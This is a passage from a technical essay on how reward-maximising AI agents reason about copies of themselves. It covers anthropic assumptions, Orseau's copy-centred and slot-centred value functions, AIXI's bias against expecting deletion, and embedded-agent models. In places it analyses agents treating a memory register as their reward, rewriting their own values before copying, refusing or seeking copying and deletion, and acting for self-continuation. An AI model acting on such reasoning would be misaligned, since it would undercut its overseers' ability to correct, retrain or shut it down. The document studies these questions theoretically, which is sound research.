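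A learner with a description-length prior generally breaks Elga's rule. If it can specify "the first machine" in one bit and "the second machine" in three, the weights are 1/2 and 1/8, so it is 80% confident of being on the first machine. If this learner were in Al's place, with the first machine as Al, its credence in heads in the coma version would jump from 10% to about 31% on waking, because heads would mean that it is on the machine it already thinks it is probably on. Elga would consider this a mistake. The prior causes no such problem if the labels have equal length, but nothing in the theory of description length makes them equal.

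Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects Elga's principle for a different reason. He distinguishes risk from uncertainty, following the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player faces risk, because she has good grounds for giving each of the 37 slots the same probability. Someone who wonders about the price of copper in twenty years faces uncertainty, because she has no grounds for assigning any precise probability. Weatherson thinks Al is uncertain in this sense about who he is, and that Elga turns this ignorance into a precise probability of one half.

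Weatherson's alternative represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. Al's credence in being Al could be the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8, as could his credence in being the duplicate. This treats the two possibilities symmetrically without assigning either a probability of one half. In the coma version, Al learns on waking that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. On Weatherson's view, Al's uncertainty about his identity then spreads to the coin, so having no reason to change his 10% credence in heads doesn't justify keeping it.

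The difference affects what the agent does. Suppose that at 12:03 each program could give up 0.3 units of reward to have register 2 hold a 1 instead of a 0 for one minute after 12:05. If the agent's credence that it is on machine 2 is one half, the trade has an expected net gain of 0.2 units and the agent should accept it. If its credence is the range from 0.2 to 0.8, the expected result ranges from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 0.5, and the agent needs a further rule to decide.

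Weatherson also shows that equal credence leads to problems when the number of copies has no limit. If there are infinitely many duplicates with serial numbers, each number must get probability zero, yet the probability of having some number is one. Another version of the problem requires only that infinitely many copies be possible. Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on 6. Otherwise he releases him and makes two duplicates, then rolls again to decide whether to torture both or make two duplicates of each, and so on. An Odysseus who thinks about the next roll puts his chance of torture at 1 in 6. But whatever the total number of Odysseuses, more than half are tortured, such as two out of three or four out of seven. Weatherson considers this good evidence against Elga's principle, though he admits it is not conclusive.

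A company has a limited number of machines, so the infinite cases matter less for the plant than the objection about risk. An operator could also settle that objection for one afternoon by drawing lots to decide which register will show 1 after 12:05. The agent would then know that its register has a one-half chance of showing 1, whichever machine it is on, and Weatherson's view would presumably allow it to use that precise figure. Without a lottery, the one half depends on a symmetry argument that he has some reason to doubt.

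### When duplicated hardware counts twice

Whichever rule it follows, the agent has to decide what counts as a copy. Computers built for reliability often contain duplicated parts, and each bit of memory might be stored in two cells that always hold the same value. If this duplication counted as two reward registers, a machine built this way would get two shares of the probability.

Bostrom (2006) considers a similar question about minds in *Quantity of experience*, arguing that two brains in identical states have two experiences, because otherwise copying a brain in severe pain would do no harm. He then asks when one mind becomes two as someone gradually splits the computer that runs it. In his example, drawing an imaginary plane along a copper wire that carries a signal changes nothing. Inserting an insulating sheet along that plane makes two wires, and moving them apart makes no further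 difference. The sheet matters because, before it was inserted, current could have flowed across the plane if something had blocked one half. With the sheet in place, each half would respond independently to different inputs.

On this test, duplicated components don't make a second mind if their outputs merge after each operation, but two complete computers without such connections do. By the same test, a doubled memory cell that feeds a single reading is one register. Two machines on the same feed have two registers, because each would keep working if someone cut the other's cable. The agent should then ignore the doubled cell when it estimates which machine it is on. One version of UDASSA would instead give the bulkier register more weight, because it weights registers by fixed-length addresses in space.

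Bostrom also finds cases where the count falls between one and two. If a leaky insulator lets signals across at random, the two halves are only partly independent, and he suggests that such a system may have a fractional quantity of experience. Suppose machine 1 is a half-separated pair that counts as 1.5 machines, and machine 2 is an ordinary one. The agent's probability of being on machine 1 would then be 1.5/2.5, or 60%. However, Bostrom's argument is about conscious experience, and a reward-seeking program may have none. His test is a reasonable way to count programs that could come to act differently, but nobody has shown that an agent's credences must match that count.

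### One register or 1,024

Elga's principle compares places within one possible world, and he rejects any extension of it to different worlds as absurd. The principle therefore gives no answer if the agent doesn't know how many machines exist. Suppose the agent at first considers it equally likely that there is one machine or that there are 1,024 identical machines on one feed.

Bostrom developed a rule for cases of this kind in response to a problem in cosmology. If the universe is large and varied enough, someone somewhere makes every possible human observation, if only because a brain with false memories occasionally forms by chance. A theory that puts the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 K and a rival that puts it at 3.1 K then both predict with certainty that somebody will measure 2.7 K. The measurement can't decide between them, just as no record could refute the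 universal environment. In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom responds with the self-sampling assumption, which is that you should reason as if you were a random member of a suitable group of observers, your reference class. If the true temperature is 3.1 K, few observers measure 2.7 K, so measuring 2.7 K is evidence against the 3.1 K theory.

He illustrates the rule with a dungeon of one hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. A prisoner who can't see the outside of her cell should be 90% confident that it is blue. Self-sampling also deals with the universal environment. After 20 steps, a randomly chosen agent has any particular record with probability 2^(−20), so the assumption lowers the probability by the same factor as the 20-bit pointer.

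Haggstrom (2022) explains in *Another presumptuous philosopher* that, under self-sampling, you start from a prior about the world that ignores your own existence, then treat yourself as a random sample from the relevant observers. The plant's agent starts with even odds between one machine and 1,024. Every machine receives the same observations under both hypotheses, so the odds stay even.

The self-indication assumption adds a step. It treats your own existence as evidence that there are many observers, and gives a world with twice as many observers twice the weight. The agent's odds become 1,024 to 1 in favour of many machines before it has looked at anything. (As the wiki entry *Self-Indication Assumption* points out, later writers use the name for what Bostrom called the combination of self-sampling and self-indication.)

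Bostrom objects to self-indication with the story of a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories left, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them that the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times more likely. In the plant example, the same reasoning would give 99.9% confidence that there are 1,024 machines without anyone checking the equipment room.

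Self-indication looks better once the agent learns which machine it is on. Suppose the company numbers its machines from 1, and the agent finds that it is on number 1. The probability of this was 1 if there is only one machine, but 1/1,024 if there are 1,024. Self-sampling now favours the single machine by 1,024 to 1, while self-indication returns to even odds. Applying self-sampling to human birth order produces the doomsday argument, according to which our early place among all humans means that there will probably not be many more. Dennis Dieks proposed self-indication in 1992 as an answer to that argument, and the physicist Ken Olum has defended it since.

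A uniform pointer charge gives the same results as self-sampling, because the 1,024 labels together weigh as much as one machine before the agent reads its number. Once it reads the number, only one label fits. UDASSA's fixed-length addresses behave like self-indication, because every additional machine adds its full weight. Choosing between lists and addresses is therefore much the same as choosing between Bostrom's two assumptions.

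| Rule | Odds of 1,024 machines against one, while all are identical | The same odds after the agent reads serial number 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1,024 |
| Self-indication | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Uniform pointer charge | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1,024 |
| No pointer charge | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The figures for self-sampling depend on a reference class that contains only the cooling machines. Bostrom's first statement of the assumption does not specify the class. Suppose it also includes 1,023 accounting programs, which exist whether there is one cooling machine or 1,024. With one cooling machine, a random member of the class has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being a cooling machine. With 1,024, the chance is 1,024 in 2,047, or about half. An agent that finds itself cooling a hall would then favour 1,024 machines over one by about 512 to 1, which is nearly as presumptuous as self-indication.

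Orseau's slot formula also includes a form of self-indication when the environment is random. Suppose the operator tosses a fair coin at noon and starts 1,023 extra machines only if it lands heads. The formula gives the agent a probability of 1/(1 + 1,023/2), or about 0.2%, of being on the first machine. Self-sampling gives just over 50%, because the agent is certainly on the first machine if the coin landed tails. But if the agent treated heads and tails as two separate environments without a pointer charge, both would keep their full weight, and its probability would also be just over 50%. An agent's estimate of its location should hardly depend on whether its programmer models the coin toss as part of one hypothesis or as two separate hypotheses.

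### How stable the signal hypothesis is

The choice among these rules does not change the odds between the signal hypothesis and the world-state hypothesis if the number of machines is independent of what the reward depends on. Self-indication favours larger numbers of machines, but equally under both hypotheses. With the plant's invented figures, the odds stay at 8 to 1 for the world-state hypothesis as long as the machines are identical.

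The analysis changes if the agent connects the two questions, perhaps because it thinks of reward as a number in memory mainly when it imagines a world full of computers. In the extreme case, its only candidates are a world-state hypothesis with one machine and a signal hypothesis with 1,024. Under self-indication, prior odds of 8 to 1 for the world state become 128 to 1 for the signal, then return to 8 to 1 for the world state when the agent reads serial number 1. Under self-sampling or a uniform pointer charge, the odds start at 8 to 1 for the world state and rise to 8,192 to 1 when the agent reads the serial number. Divergence divides the odds of the signal hypothesis by 1,024 under all three rules. Self-indication differs only in starting with much higher odds for the signal, so it can make an agent act on the signal hypothesis before the machines diverge and abandon it afterwards.

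Without a pointer charge, the odds would stay at 8 to 1 throughout. This stability would be a flaw, because evidence about which machine the agent is on would not make the hypothesis more or less likely.

Predictions under the signal hypothesis are a separate matter, and here the number of copies has a large effect even when the agent knows it. With two machines, equal credence gives the agent a probability of one half of receiving a 1 after 12:05. If the operator starts another 1,022 machines whose registers will show 0, the probability falls to 1/1,024, although nothing has happened to register 1 or to the hall. Under the world-state hypothesis, the expected reward is the same as before, because there is still one hall and it is still cool. (With a separate hall for each machine, both predictions would move.)

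Anyone who can start machines can therefore change what such an agent expects to receive. Elga is uneasy about a similar result: Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by making hundreds of duplicates that will be tortured if they surrender, his enemies could make thousands that will be tortured if they don't, and the fate of the Earth would depend on who made more. Self-sampling and self-indication both allow this kind of manipulation in a world whose population the agent knows. Labels of unequal length limit it. If the label for "the first machine" is one bit long and the labels form a prefix-free code, that machine keeps at least half the weight however many others the operator starts. Weatherson's ranges avoid the precise shift from 1/2 to 1/1,024 but leave the agent with no definite expectation.

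An agent that learns which machine it is on is certain only until it is next copied. If a company cloned machine 1, including its memory, onto all the other machines every night, the agent would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being on any given machine after each cloning, until it received an input that the other machines did not.

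## Which copies' rewards count as the agent's own future

The cooling plant's agent is supposed to maximise its future reward, but after it is copied at noon, two programs will have its memories. From 12:05, the program on machine 1 will receive a reward of 1 every minute and the program on machine 2 will receive 0.

The usual formula for value has no room for this. For an agent that knows its environment μ, the value of taking action a after history h is

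V(h, a) = Σ_o μ(o | h, a) × [r(o) + γ V(h a o)],

where the sum runs over the possible next observations o, r(o) is the reward contained in o, and V(h a o) is the value of acting as well as possible afterwards. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the agent has to wait for it. The formula assumes that one next observation will follow each action, and after a copy there are two. Orseau found no single obvious way to extend it. In his list of candidates, the agent could count the rewards that go to

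- slot 1 only;
- the slot it occupies now;
- the slot whose number is the t-th prime, at step t;
- the first of its copies;
- all of its copies, perhaps with weights;
- whichever of its copies receive the least;
- every agent with exactly the same history, related or not;
- every agent that shares an ancestor with it;
- every agent that has at some point output the actions 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.

The prime-number rule is hardly a serious proposal, but it is as well defined as the others and consistent with the instruction to maximise future reward. Before any copying, several of these rules give the same answer.

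### Three value functions

Orseau works out three of the candidates in detail. The copy-centred agent counts the rewards of all its direct copies, suitably weighted:

V_copy(h, a) = Σ_i P_i(h) Σ_j W_ij Σ_o μ(i→j, o | h, a) × [r(o) + γ V_copy(h a o)].

Here P_i(h) is the agent's estimate, from its history, of the probability that it is in slot i. W_ij is the weight of the copy that goes from slot i to slot j, and μ(i→j, o | h, a) is the probability that the environment makes that copy and shows it o. In a deterministic environment, W_ij is one divided by the number of direct copies. At noon in the plant, each machine gets a weight of 1/2.

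The weights keep the sum finite. Suppose the operator doubled the number of machines every minute, every register showed 1, and γ were 0.9. If each copy had a weight of 1, the 2^n copies existing n minutes ahead would contribute 2^n × 0.9^n, or 1.8^n. The total would be infinite, and the agent could not compare plans. With weights that add up to 1 at every split, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which is 10. Any weights adding up to 1 would work, and Orseau says he chose equal ones arbitrarily.

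In his conference slides, Orseau gives two readings of this agent. It may care about all its direct copies, or it may predict that it will become one of them without knowing which. The equal weights suit the second reading better. An agent that doesn't know which copy it will become can reasonably give each a probability of one half, but it is odd for an agent that cares about its copies to value the one on machine 1 half as much because another exists on machine 2.

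The formula also gives a strange result when the copying is random, a case Orseau's experiments avoid. Suppose the operator tosses a coin at noon to decide whether to put the program on machine 1 or machine 2, so that exactly one program continues. Each destination has a weight of 1/2 and a probability of 1/2, so each contributes a quarter of the reward, and the agent values a guaranteed reward of 1 at only 0.5. Orseau keeps the copying probability in the formula so that a risk of deletion lowers the value, but this example has no such risk. Dividing by the number of copies made in each outcome of the toss would remove the error.

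The static slot-centred agent counts only the rewards delivered at one slot, fixed in advance. For slot 1, the formula is

V_static(h, a) = Σ_o μ(1→1, o | h, a, in slot 1 so far) × [r(o) + γ V_static(h a o)].

Orseau compares the slot to the only bank account whose balance the agent wants to increase. All the agent's copies have this same aim, wherever they run. The formula counts only an agent that has never left the slot, because otherwise it would have to allow for other agents that might move in. If the operator moved the program to machine 2 and the program could tell this from its history, every action would have a value of zero from then on.

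The dynamic slot-centred agent counts the rewards of the slot it occupies at the moment of planning. It estimates which slot that is and averages over the possibilities:

V_dyn(h, a) = Σ_i P_i(h) × V_i(h, a),

V_i(h, a) = Σ_o μ(i→i, o | h, a) × [r(o) + γ V_i(h a o, a*)].

The symbol a* stands for the action the agent will take at the next step, which is the one that maximises V_dyn at that point. This action can differ from the one that is best for slot i.

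### An agent at odds with its own copies

An agent that mispredicts its own later choices can make serious mistakes. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe an agent that counts only rewards from the present step and the next. It can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows with waiting, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. The agent waits one step because 2/3 is better than 1/2, then waits again because 3/4 is better than 2/3, and it never collects anything. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes such time inconsistency to bad planning, since the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions, and avoids it with a fixed lifetime and recursive value functions.

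Copying causes the dynamic slot-centred agent's change of aim. Suppose the trade offered at 12:03 instead lets each program give up 0.3 units to make its own register show 1 for one minute after 12:05. The program on machine 1 would lose 0.3, because its register will show 1 anyway, and the program on machine 2 would gain 0.7. Neither can tell which machine it is on, so each still expects a net gain of 0.2, and both accept the trade.

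At 11:59 the agent knows that it is on machine 1 and counts only register 1. It would prefer the program on machine 1 to refuse the offer, but it has no reason to expect a refusal. If it planned on a refusal, it would make the same kind of mistake as the agent that never collects. Because the formula contains a*, the agent correctly predicts that its successor will accept the offer and subtracts 0.3 from the rewards it expects on machine 1.

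The prediction is correct, but the conflict remains. At 11:59 the agent would give up any amount below 0.3 units (ignoring discounting) to have the operator display each machine's number at noon, because a program that knew it was on machine 1 would refuse to give up reward. Lattimore and Hutter similarly argue that agents that know their discounting will change may benefit from giving up some reward to bind themselves in advance.

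The static agent has no such conflict, since it counts register 1 at both times. Both of its copies refuse, including the program on machine 2, which would have gained 0.7. The copy-centred agent has no conflict either, because it gives the machines equal weight at both 11:59 and 12:03 and expects a gain of 0.2 each time.

The copy-centred agent's agreement with its future copies depends on Orseau's assumption that copies don't affect one another. A comment on the LessWrong post *Where do selfish values come from?* describes a conflict that can arise without this assumption. You are about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. If you weight the copies equally, these options are worth 0.5 and 1 to you before the copying, so you want the copy to choose the 2 units. But the copy will count only its own future and take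 the 1 unit. The commenter concludes that you would want to turn yourself into a different kind of agent before being copied.

The post considers an agent that at first cares about everyone, but after each observation stops caring about anyone who has not made the same one. This is close to the copy-centred agent, whose concern for a copy ends when the two diverge. The post argues that such an agent would rewrite itself to keep its present values permanently. If the plant's agent could rewrite its own program at 11:59, it might therefore fix its concern for both registers before the operator started machine 2. A designer who chose a copy-centred value function could then end up with programs that no longer use it.

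### Moving to another machine for a reward

In *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, Orseau (2014) uses agents' choices in two thought experiments to find out what they treat as themselves. If a rational agent refuses a paid action because of its side effects, then something in those side effects makes whoever gets the pay, by the agent's own standard, a different agent from the one who acted. The results are theorems about idealised agents with unlimited computing power, not tests of built systems.

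In one experiment, a cut-and-paste, the agent at every step either stays in its slot and receives a reward R', or moves to the next slot and receives R. When it moves, nothing remains in the old slot, so there is only ever one agent. In the plant, this would be like the operator offering to transfer the running program to a new machine whose register gives higher rewards.

The copy-centred agent has one direct copy, with a weight of 1, whichever action it takes. That copy will face the same choice with the same rewards at the next step. If F is the value of that future, the agent compares R + γF for moving with R' + γF for not moving, so it moves exactly when R is greater than R'.

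The slot-centred agents never move as long as R' is above zero, however large R is. If the agent leaves, its old slot delivers no further reward to it, so moving is worth zero, while staying is worth at least R'. Orseau calls these agents locationists and calls the copy-centred agent a contentist because it follows the content of its memory wherever it goes.

AIXI has a single channel and does not represent slots. Its history records actions and rewards but not where they occurred. The cut-and-paste environment produces the same history as a machine with two buttons, one giving R' and the other R. Orseau proves that for any margin ε > 0, there is a history after which AIXI moves if R exceeds R' by more than ε and stays if R' exceeds R by more than ε. A long enough history rules out nearly all the environments that could behave differently from the two-button machine. Since rewards lie between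 0 and 1, the rest can yield a discounted total of at most 1/(1−γ), and their combined weight is too small for this to change AIXI's choice.

The theorem proves that such a history exists, but AIXI wouldn't necessarily produce it if left alone. For example, an AIXI with one of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors might never press the second button.

### Copying first and deleting afterwards

In the other experiment, the agent again receives R' if it stays. If it accepts the offer, the environment copies it into another slot and leaves the original in place. The copy in the new slot receives R. The one in the old slot receives 0, and the environment deletes it at the next step. The result is the same as in the cut-and-paste, with one agent in the new slot and a reward of R, except that a second program exists for one step.

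The copy-centred agent now asks for much more. If it never accepts, its value is

R' + γR' + γ²R' + ... = R'/(1−γ).

Let V be the value of accepting every time. Half the weight goes to the program in the old slot, which receives nothing now or later. The other half goes to the program in the new slot, which receives R and then faces the same choice again. So

V = ½ × 0 + ½ × (R + γV),

which gives V = R/(2−γ). The agent's situation is the same each time it can choose, so Orseau needs to compare only these two policies. The agent accepts if and only if R/(2−γ) is greater than R'/(1−γ), or

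R > R' × (2−γ)/(1−γ).

At γ = 0.9 the fraction is 1.1/0.1 = 11, so R must be more than 11 times R'. At γ = 0.99 the fraction is 1.01/0.01 = 101. The fraction equals 1 + 1/(1−γ), and 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. For a plant agent that looked a year ahead in one-minute steps, R would have to be more than 525,601 times its usual reward.

If R' is 1 and γ is 0.9, staying forever is worth 10. If the agent accepts once and then stays, half its weight goes to a program that gets R followed by a future worth 9, so the total is ½ × (R + 9). This exceeds 10 only if R exceeds 11. The threshold is so high because a copy that lasts one step halves the value of everything the agent would have received.

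An ordinary risk of death would produce the same figures. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give an example in which one action safely gives a reward of 1 and another gives 2 but ends the interaction half the time. If each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3 as much as always taking the safe one. For the copy-centred agent with R = 2, R' = 1 and γ = 1/2, accepting is worth 4/3 and staying is worth 2, which is the same ratio. The agent treats copying as a risk to its own existence, although one program is certain to continue and collect R. This makes sense if the agent expects to become one of the copies, but much less sense if it only cares about them.

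The factor of 11 also depends on the equal weights. Orseau doesn't calculate other cases, but if the surviving copy has weight w, the same reasoning gives a threshold of R'(1−γw)/(w(1−γ)). When w and γ are both 0.9, the threshold is about 2.1R'. If both copies had a weight of 1, the threshold would fall to R', as in the cut-and-paste case, and the sum would still be finite because only one program survives each step. A designer who chose equal weights as a technical fix would also make the agent much more reluctant to accept this kind of transfer.

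The slot-centred agents refuse this offer too, at any price, because their own slot would receive 0 and then nothing.

| Agent | Cut and paste | Copy, then delete |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-centred | Moves if R > R' | Accepts if R > R'(2−γ)/(1−γ) |
| Static or dynamic slot-centred | Never moves | Never accepts |
| AIXI, after a suitable history | Moves if R > R' | Accepts if R > R' |

(The slot-centred results require R' to be above zero, and AIXI's require a margin, which can be as small as one likes.)

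### Why AIXI never expects to be the deleted copy

AIXI accepts the second offer as readily as the first. Suppose it has accepted 20 times. Twenty programs received a 0 and disappeared one step later, and the single program still running remembers accepting 20 times and receiving R every time. If it began with even odds between "accepting always pays R" and "accepting pays R or 0 with equal probability", the odds are now 2^20 (about a million) to 1 in favor of the first hypothesis. When it accepts for the 21st time, one of the two resulting programs will again receive 0. That program will see that the prediction was wrong, but it will have only one more step to act on this.

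Orseau calls this a kind of anthropic bias. Any AIXI program that can be asked about the offer has survived all the earlier copyings, so it never expects to be the copy the environment deletes. Surviving more copyings strengthens this belief.

Giving the learner a copy-centred value function would not be enough to fix this. Orseau expects learners with any of his value functions to act like AIXI as long as they consider all computable environments, because they observe no evidence that a copy exists. He therefore informs them by restricting their hypotheses to environments that copy and delete in the way described, with every computable rule for numbering the slots. The copy-centred learner then behaves exactly like the copy-centred agent that knows its environment. If γ is 0.9 and R is twice R', one would expect the uninformed learner to accept every time after enough experience, and the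 informed learner to refuse every time. They would differ, despite having the same value function and facing the same rewards, because only the informed learner can represent the program that will be deleted.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) finds a similar effect without any copying. AIXI's hypotheses include programs that may stop producing output. For such a program, the probabilities of all possible next observations add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die at the next step, meaning it will receive no more observations and take no more actions.

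Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with a safe one that gives the same observations but never kills the agent. Each time the agent survives a risk, its belief in the risky environment falls relative to the safe one. If the risk is 1% a step and the odds start even, surviving 1,000 steps brings them to about 23,000 to 1 for safety, even though the real risk is still 1%. Only the agent's death could correct this belief, and the agent can't learn from its own death. The researchers prove that, along the course the agent actually takes, its estimated probability of dying tends to zero whatever the true risk.

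This confidence has a limit, which they illustrate with a cliff. Walking along the top is always safe, and jumping off is always fatal. An agent that never jumps gets no evidence about jumping, so it keeps believing that a jump might kill it. AIXI becomes sure that it will survive what it has been doing, but its doubts about other actions can last forever. So a program that has always refused to be copied will gain no confidence that copying is safe.

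Wyeth and Hutter question whether the shortfall has much to do with death, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying. They find it equally natural to interpret it as total ignorance, because some of the programs the agent relies on have stopped making predictions. On that interpretation, a shrinking shortfall would mean that the agent is less ignorant rather than more confident of surviving. Neither the 23,000 to 1 in the example nor Orseau's copying experiment depends on this dispute. Any Bayesian comparing those two hypotheses would reach 23,000 to 1, and in Orseau's experiment the environment does delete a program.

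Martin and colleagues also show that an agent's attitude to death can depend on the range of its rewards. Their formula for value counts death as a reward of zero forever. An agent with rewards between 0 and 1 therefore avoids certain death, while one that knows its environment and has only negative rewards seeks it. In most reinforcement learning theory, by contrast, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how the agent should act.

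Orseau's slot-centred agents have the same weakness, but his experiments don't show it because they use only non-negative rewards for staying. Suppose the plant's designers subtract 2 from every reward, so that a cool minute gives −1 instead of 1. Staying is now worth less than zero, while moving away is still worth zero to the slot-centred agent. The agent, which no reward could persuade to move before the change, now takes the first chance to leave and would even accept some penalty to do so.

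### Identity by habit

A static slot-centred agent that knows its environment refuses both offers, but a learner with the same value function may accept. The learner values reward at slot 1 but cannot observe which slot it is in. Orseau gives it the copying-and-deleting environments with every computable rule for numbering the slots, and sets R equal to R' so that the rewards favour neither action. He then supposes that someone forces the learner from the start to follow a fixed computable policy, such as always accepting or always refusing. He proves that if this lasts long enough, the learner will keep to the policy forever after the forcing stops.

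The proof relies on what the learner ignores. An environment in which the agent has already left slot 1 contributes nothing to its value, so it no longer affects any decision. That leaves the environments in which the agent has been on slot 1 throughout, and these fall into two groups:

- Some will keep the agent on slot 1 for as long as it follows the policy. Their total weight w never changes.
- The others will remove it from slot 1 at some later step, even if it follows the policy. Each of these drops out when that step arrives, so their total weight ε shrinks towards zero.

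One environment in the first group keeps the agent on slot 1 while it follows the policy, but moves it to slot 2 as soon as it does anything else. This environment has weight v. Following the policy is worth at least w × R/(1−γ), and departing from it is worth less than (w − v + ε) × R/(1−γ). Once ε is smaller than v, the agent does better by following the policy. For example, if w is 0.6, v is 0.01, ε has fallen to 0.005, R is 1 and γ is 0.9, following the policy is worth at least 6 and departing from it is worth less than 5.95.

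The learner has no evidence that a change would take it off slot 1, but it can't rule this out without trying, as with the jump from the cliff. Orseau describes this behaviour as habit and as a "fear" of the unknown. The environment responsible for it resembles the one in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which also punishes the first departure from a policy. They had to give theirs an especially large weight, but here any positive weight is enough because the agent has nothing to gain by changing.

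For the same reason, the habit may be easy to break. Orseau proves the result only for equal rewards. With the invented weights above, the bound no longer guarantees the habit once the other action's reward is about 1% larger, since 0.6/0.595 is roughly 1.008. The proof also does not specify how long the forcing must last. Orseau proves no corresponding theorem for the dynamic slot-centred learner.

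Orseau's slides give a human version. You go to sleep in a grey room, and during the night a machine duplicates you. It moves the left copy to a blue room, where he wakes up and receives $100,000, and the right copy to a red room, where he is painlessly killed. Suppose you have been through this on 1,000 nights, without the money, and have always woken in the blue room. Orseau asks whether you would now accept the deal, and whether you would accept it if you learned that tonight the left copy will go to the red room and the right copy to the blue one.

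The swap makes no difference to someone who expects to become either copy, because one copy still wakes in each room. For someone who identifies with the left copy, it determines whether they receive $100,000 or die. The 1,000 mornings can't show which view is right, because whoever wakes in the blue room would remember them in either case.

### What the plant's records leave open

For the plant's agent, the three value functions become three versions of the signal hypothesis. Reward could be the number in register 1, the number in the register of the machine the agent is on when it plans, or the numbers in the registers of all its direct copies, equally weighted. While there is only one machine and the operator copies nothing, all three refer to the same memory cell, so a year of normal running leaves their relative odds unchanged from the prior.

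Suppose the agent has to choose a setting at 11:59, before the copying. Setting A will add 0.4 to register 1 in every minute after 12:05, and setting B will add 1 to register 2. Under either of the slot-centred hypotheses, A is worth 0.4 a minute and B is worth nothing. Under the copy-centred hypothesis, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.5. The agent should therefore choose A under the slot-centred hypotheses and B under the copy-centred one, even though all three predict the same past rewards.

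If the agent gives each hypothesis a probability of one third, A is worth about 0.33 a minute on average and B about 0.17, so it chooses A. But if the copy-centred hypothesis is two bits shorter than the other two, its probability is two thirds. A is then worth about 0.27 and B about 0.33, so the agent chooses B. Changing the programming language can easily make a two-bit difference. The designer's choice of language could therefore determine which machine benefits in the afternoon, even though it had no effect on the agent's predictions about reward during the year.

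More evidence arrives at 12:05, too late to inform the choice of setting, and it doesn't settle the matter. With setting A, only the program on machine 1 can go on believing that its reward is the number in register 1. The hypothesis that the reward is the number in the register of the machine the agent is on fits both programs' records. It would still fit after any number of further moves, because each program always reads its reward from the machine it is running on. Neither program ever receives an average of the two registers, which is what the copy-centred agent was trying to maximise at 11:59.

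A designer could write one of Orseau's value functions into the program, and the agent would then not need to learn which copies count. An agent that must learn what it is rewarded for has to rely on its prior to determine which copies count, at least the first time it is copied.

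## When the world itself computes the agent and its register

Orseau's slots record which machine each copy runs on, but not the memory cell that holds the reward. AIXI leaves out that cell too. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him. AIXI could learn that the cooling plant contains a computer with a number in its register, but it never has to identify that number as its reward, because its reward arrives over a channel that has no location in the plant.

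A physical agent's code, memory and register are all parts of the world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) models this in two steps. It first lets the environment rewrite the agent, then has the environment do the agent's computing as well.

### From a rewritable program to a computed one

In the usual model, a program outputs an action and the environment returns an observation. In the first of Orseau and Ring's steps, the program also proposes its own successor, perhaps the same code with the latest observation written into memory. The environment then determines which program runs next. At the plant, that could be the proposed program, except that the controller has changed the 1 in the register to a 0. It could also be a new version that a technician installed at noon. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI cannot predict such an update even in principle.

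The agent and the environment take turns writing to the same memory, so they no longer need separate channels for actions and observations. For example, a valve command is a number in memory that the valve's driver reads, and a pressure reading is a number that a sensor writes there. But an environment that can read the agent's code can also give it less reward because of that code. For any program, some environment always gives that program a reward of 0 and every other program a reward of 1, so no program is optimal in every environment.

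In the first step, an outside device with unlimited power still does the computing and returns its results instantly. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes a game in which this matters. An agent may take one prize from a box, or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires a very long computation, and a thermometer makes the box destroy its prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. So whether the agent gets one prize, ten or none depends on how it computes as well as on what it does, and a model like AIXI's can't represent that. The plant has a similar problem if the agent's machine stands in the hall the agent cools, because a long calculation warms the air.

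In the second step, the environment runs the program too. The program gets whatever processor time and memory the machine provides, so the model needs no separate time limit. The value of a history is

V(π_<t) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_<t) × [γ_t u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)],

where the sum runs over every possible π_t. Here π_t is the content, at step t, of the part of the world that counts as the agent, including its code, memory and register. The sequence π_<t contains everything before step t, and π_1:t also includes step t. The distribution ρ gives the probability that the content becomes π_t, based on the best available beliefs about how the world works. The utility function u gives the sequence a score between 0 and 1. The horizon function γ_t is the weight of step t, and the weights add up to 1 over all time, which keeps the total finite. The last term is the value of everything that happens after step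 t.

The best agent is the initial program π_1 with the highest V among all programs of at most l bits. Orseau and Ring describe l as the number of bits that the programmers are ready to use, and the program may grow longer than this after the first step. Unlike the value functions for slots, V involves no choice of action, because the running program's behaviour follows from the physics in ρ. The only choice is the programmers' choice of π_1, and the programmers are also part of the environment.

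### Choosing a window

An agent's boundary can blur as soon as the agent interacts with its surroundings. Orseau and Ring therefore suggest viewing the later π_t as a window onto the part of the world that the utility and horizon functions use to value the agent. Their example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change by the same rule. Some of the agent's cells form a pattern called its "heart", and the utility u is 1 as long as the pattern survives. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and the window has to follow it. The window could also cover the whole grid, with u counting all live cells.

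The paper doesn't discuss duplicated rewards, but the plant's two machines fit its model. Suppose the window covers only register 1, and u is the number in it. After the operator starts machine 2 at noon, V is the same whether register 2 holds a 1 or a 0, and even if someone scraps machine 2, as long as nothing that happens at machine 2 affects register 1. The plant's physics doesn't require this window. A designer could equally have chosen register 2, the average of the two registers, or the air in the hall.

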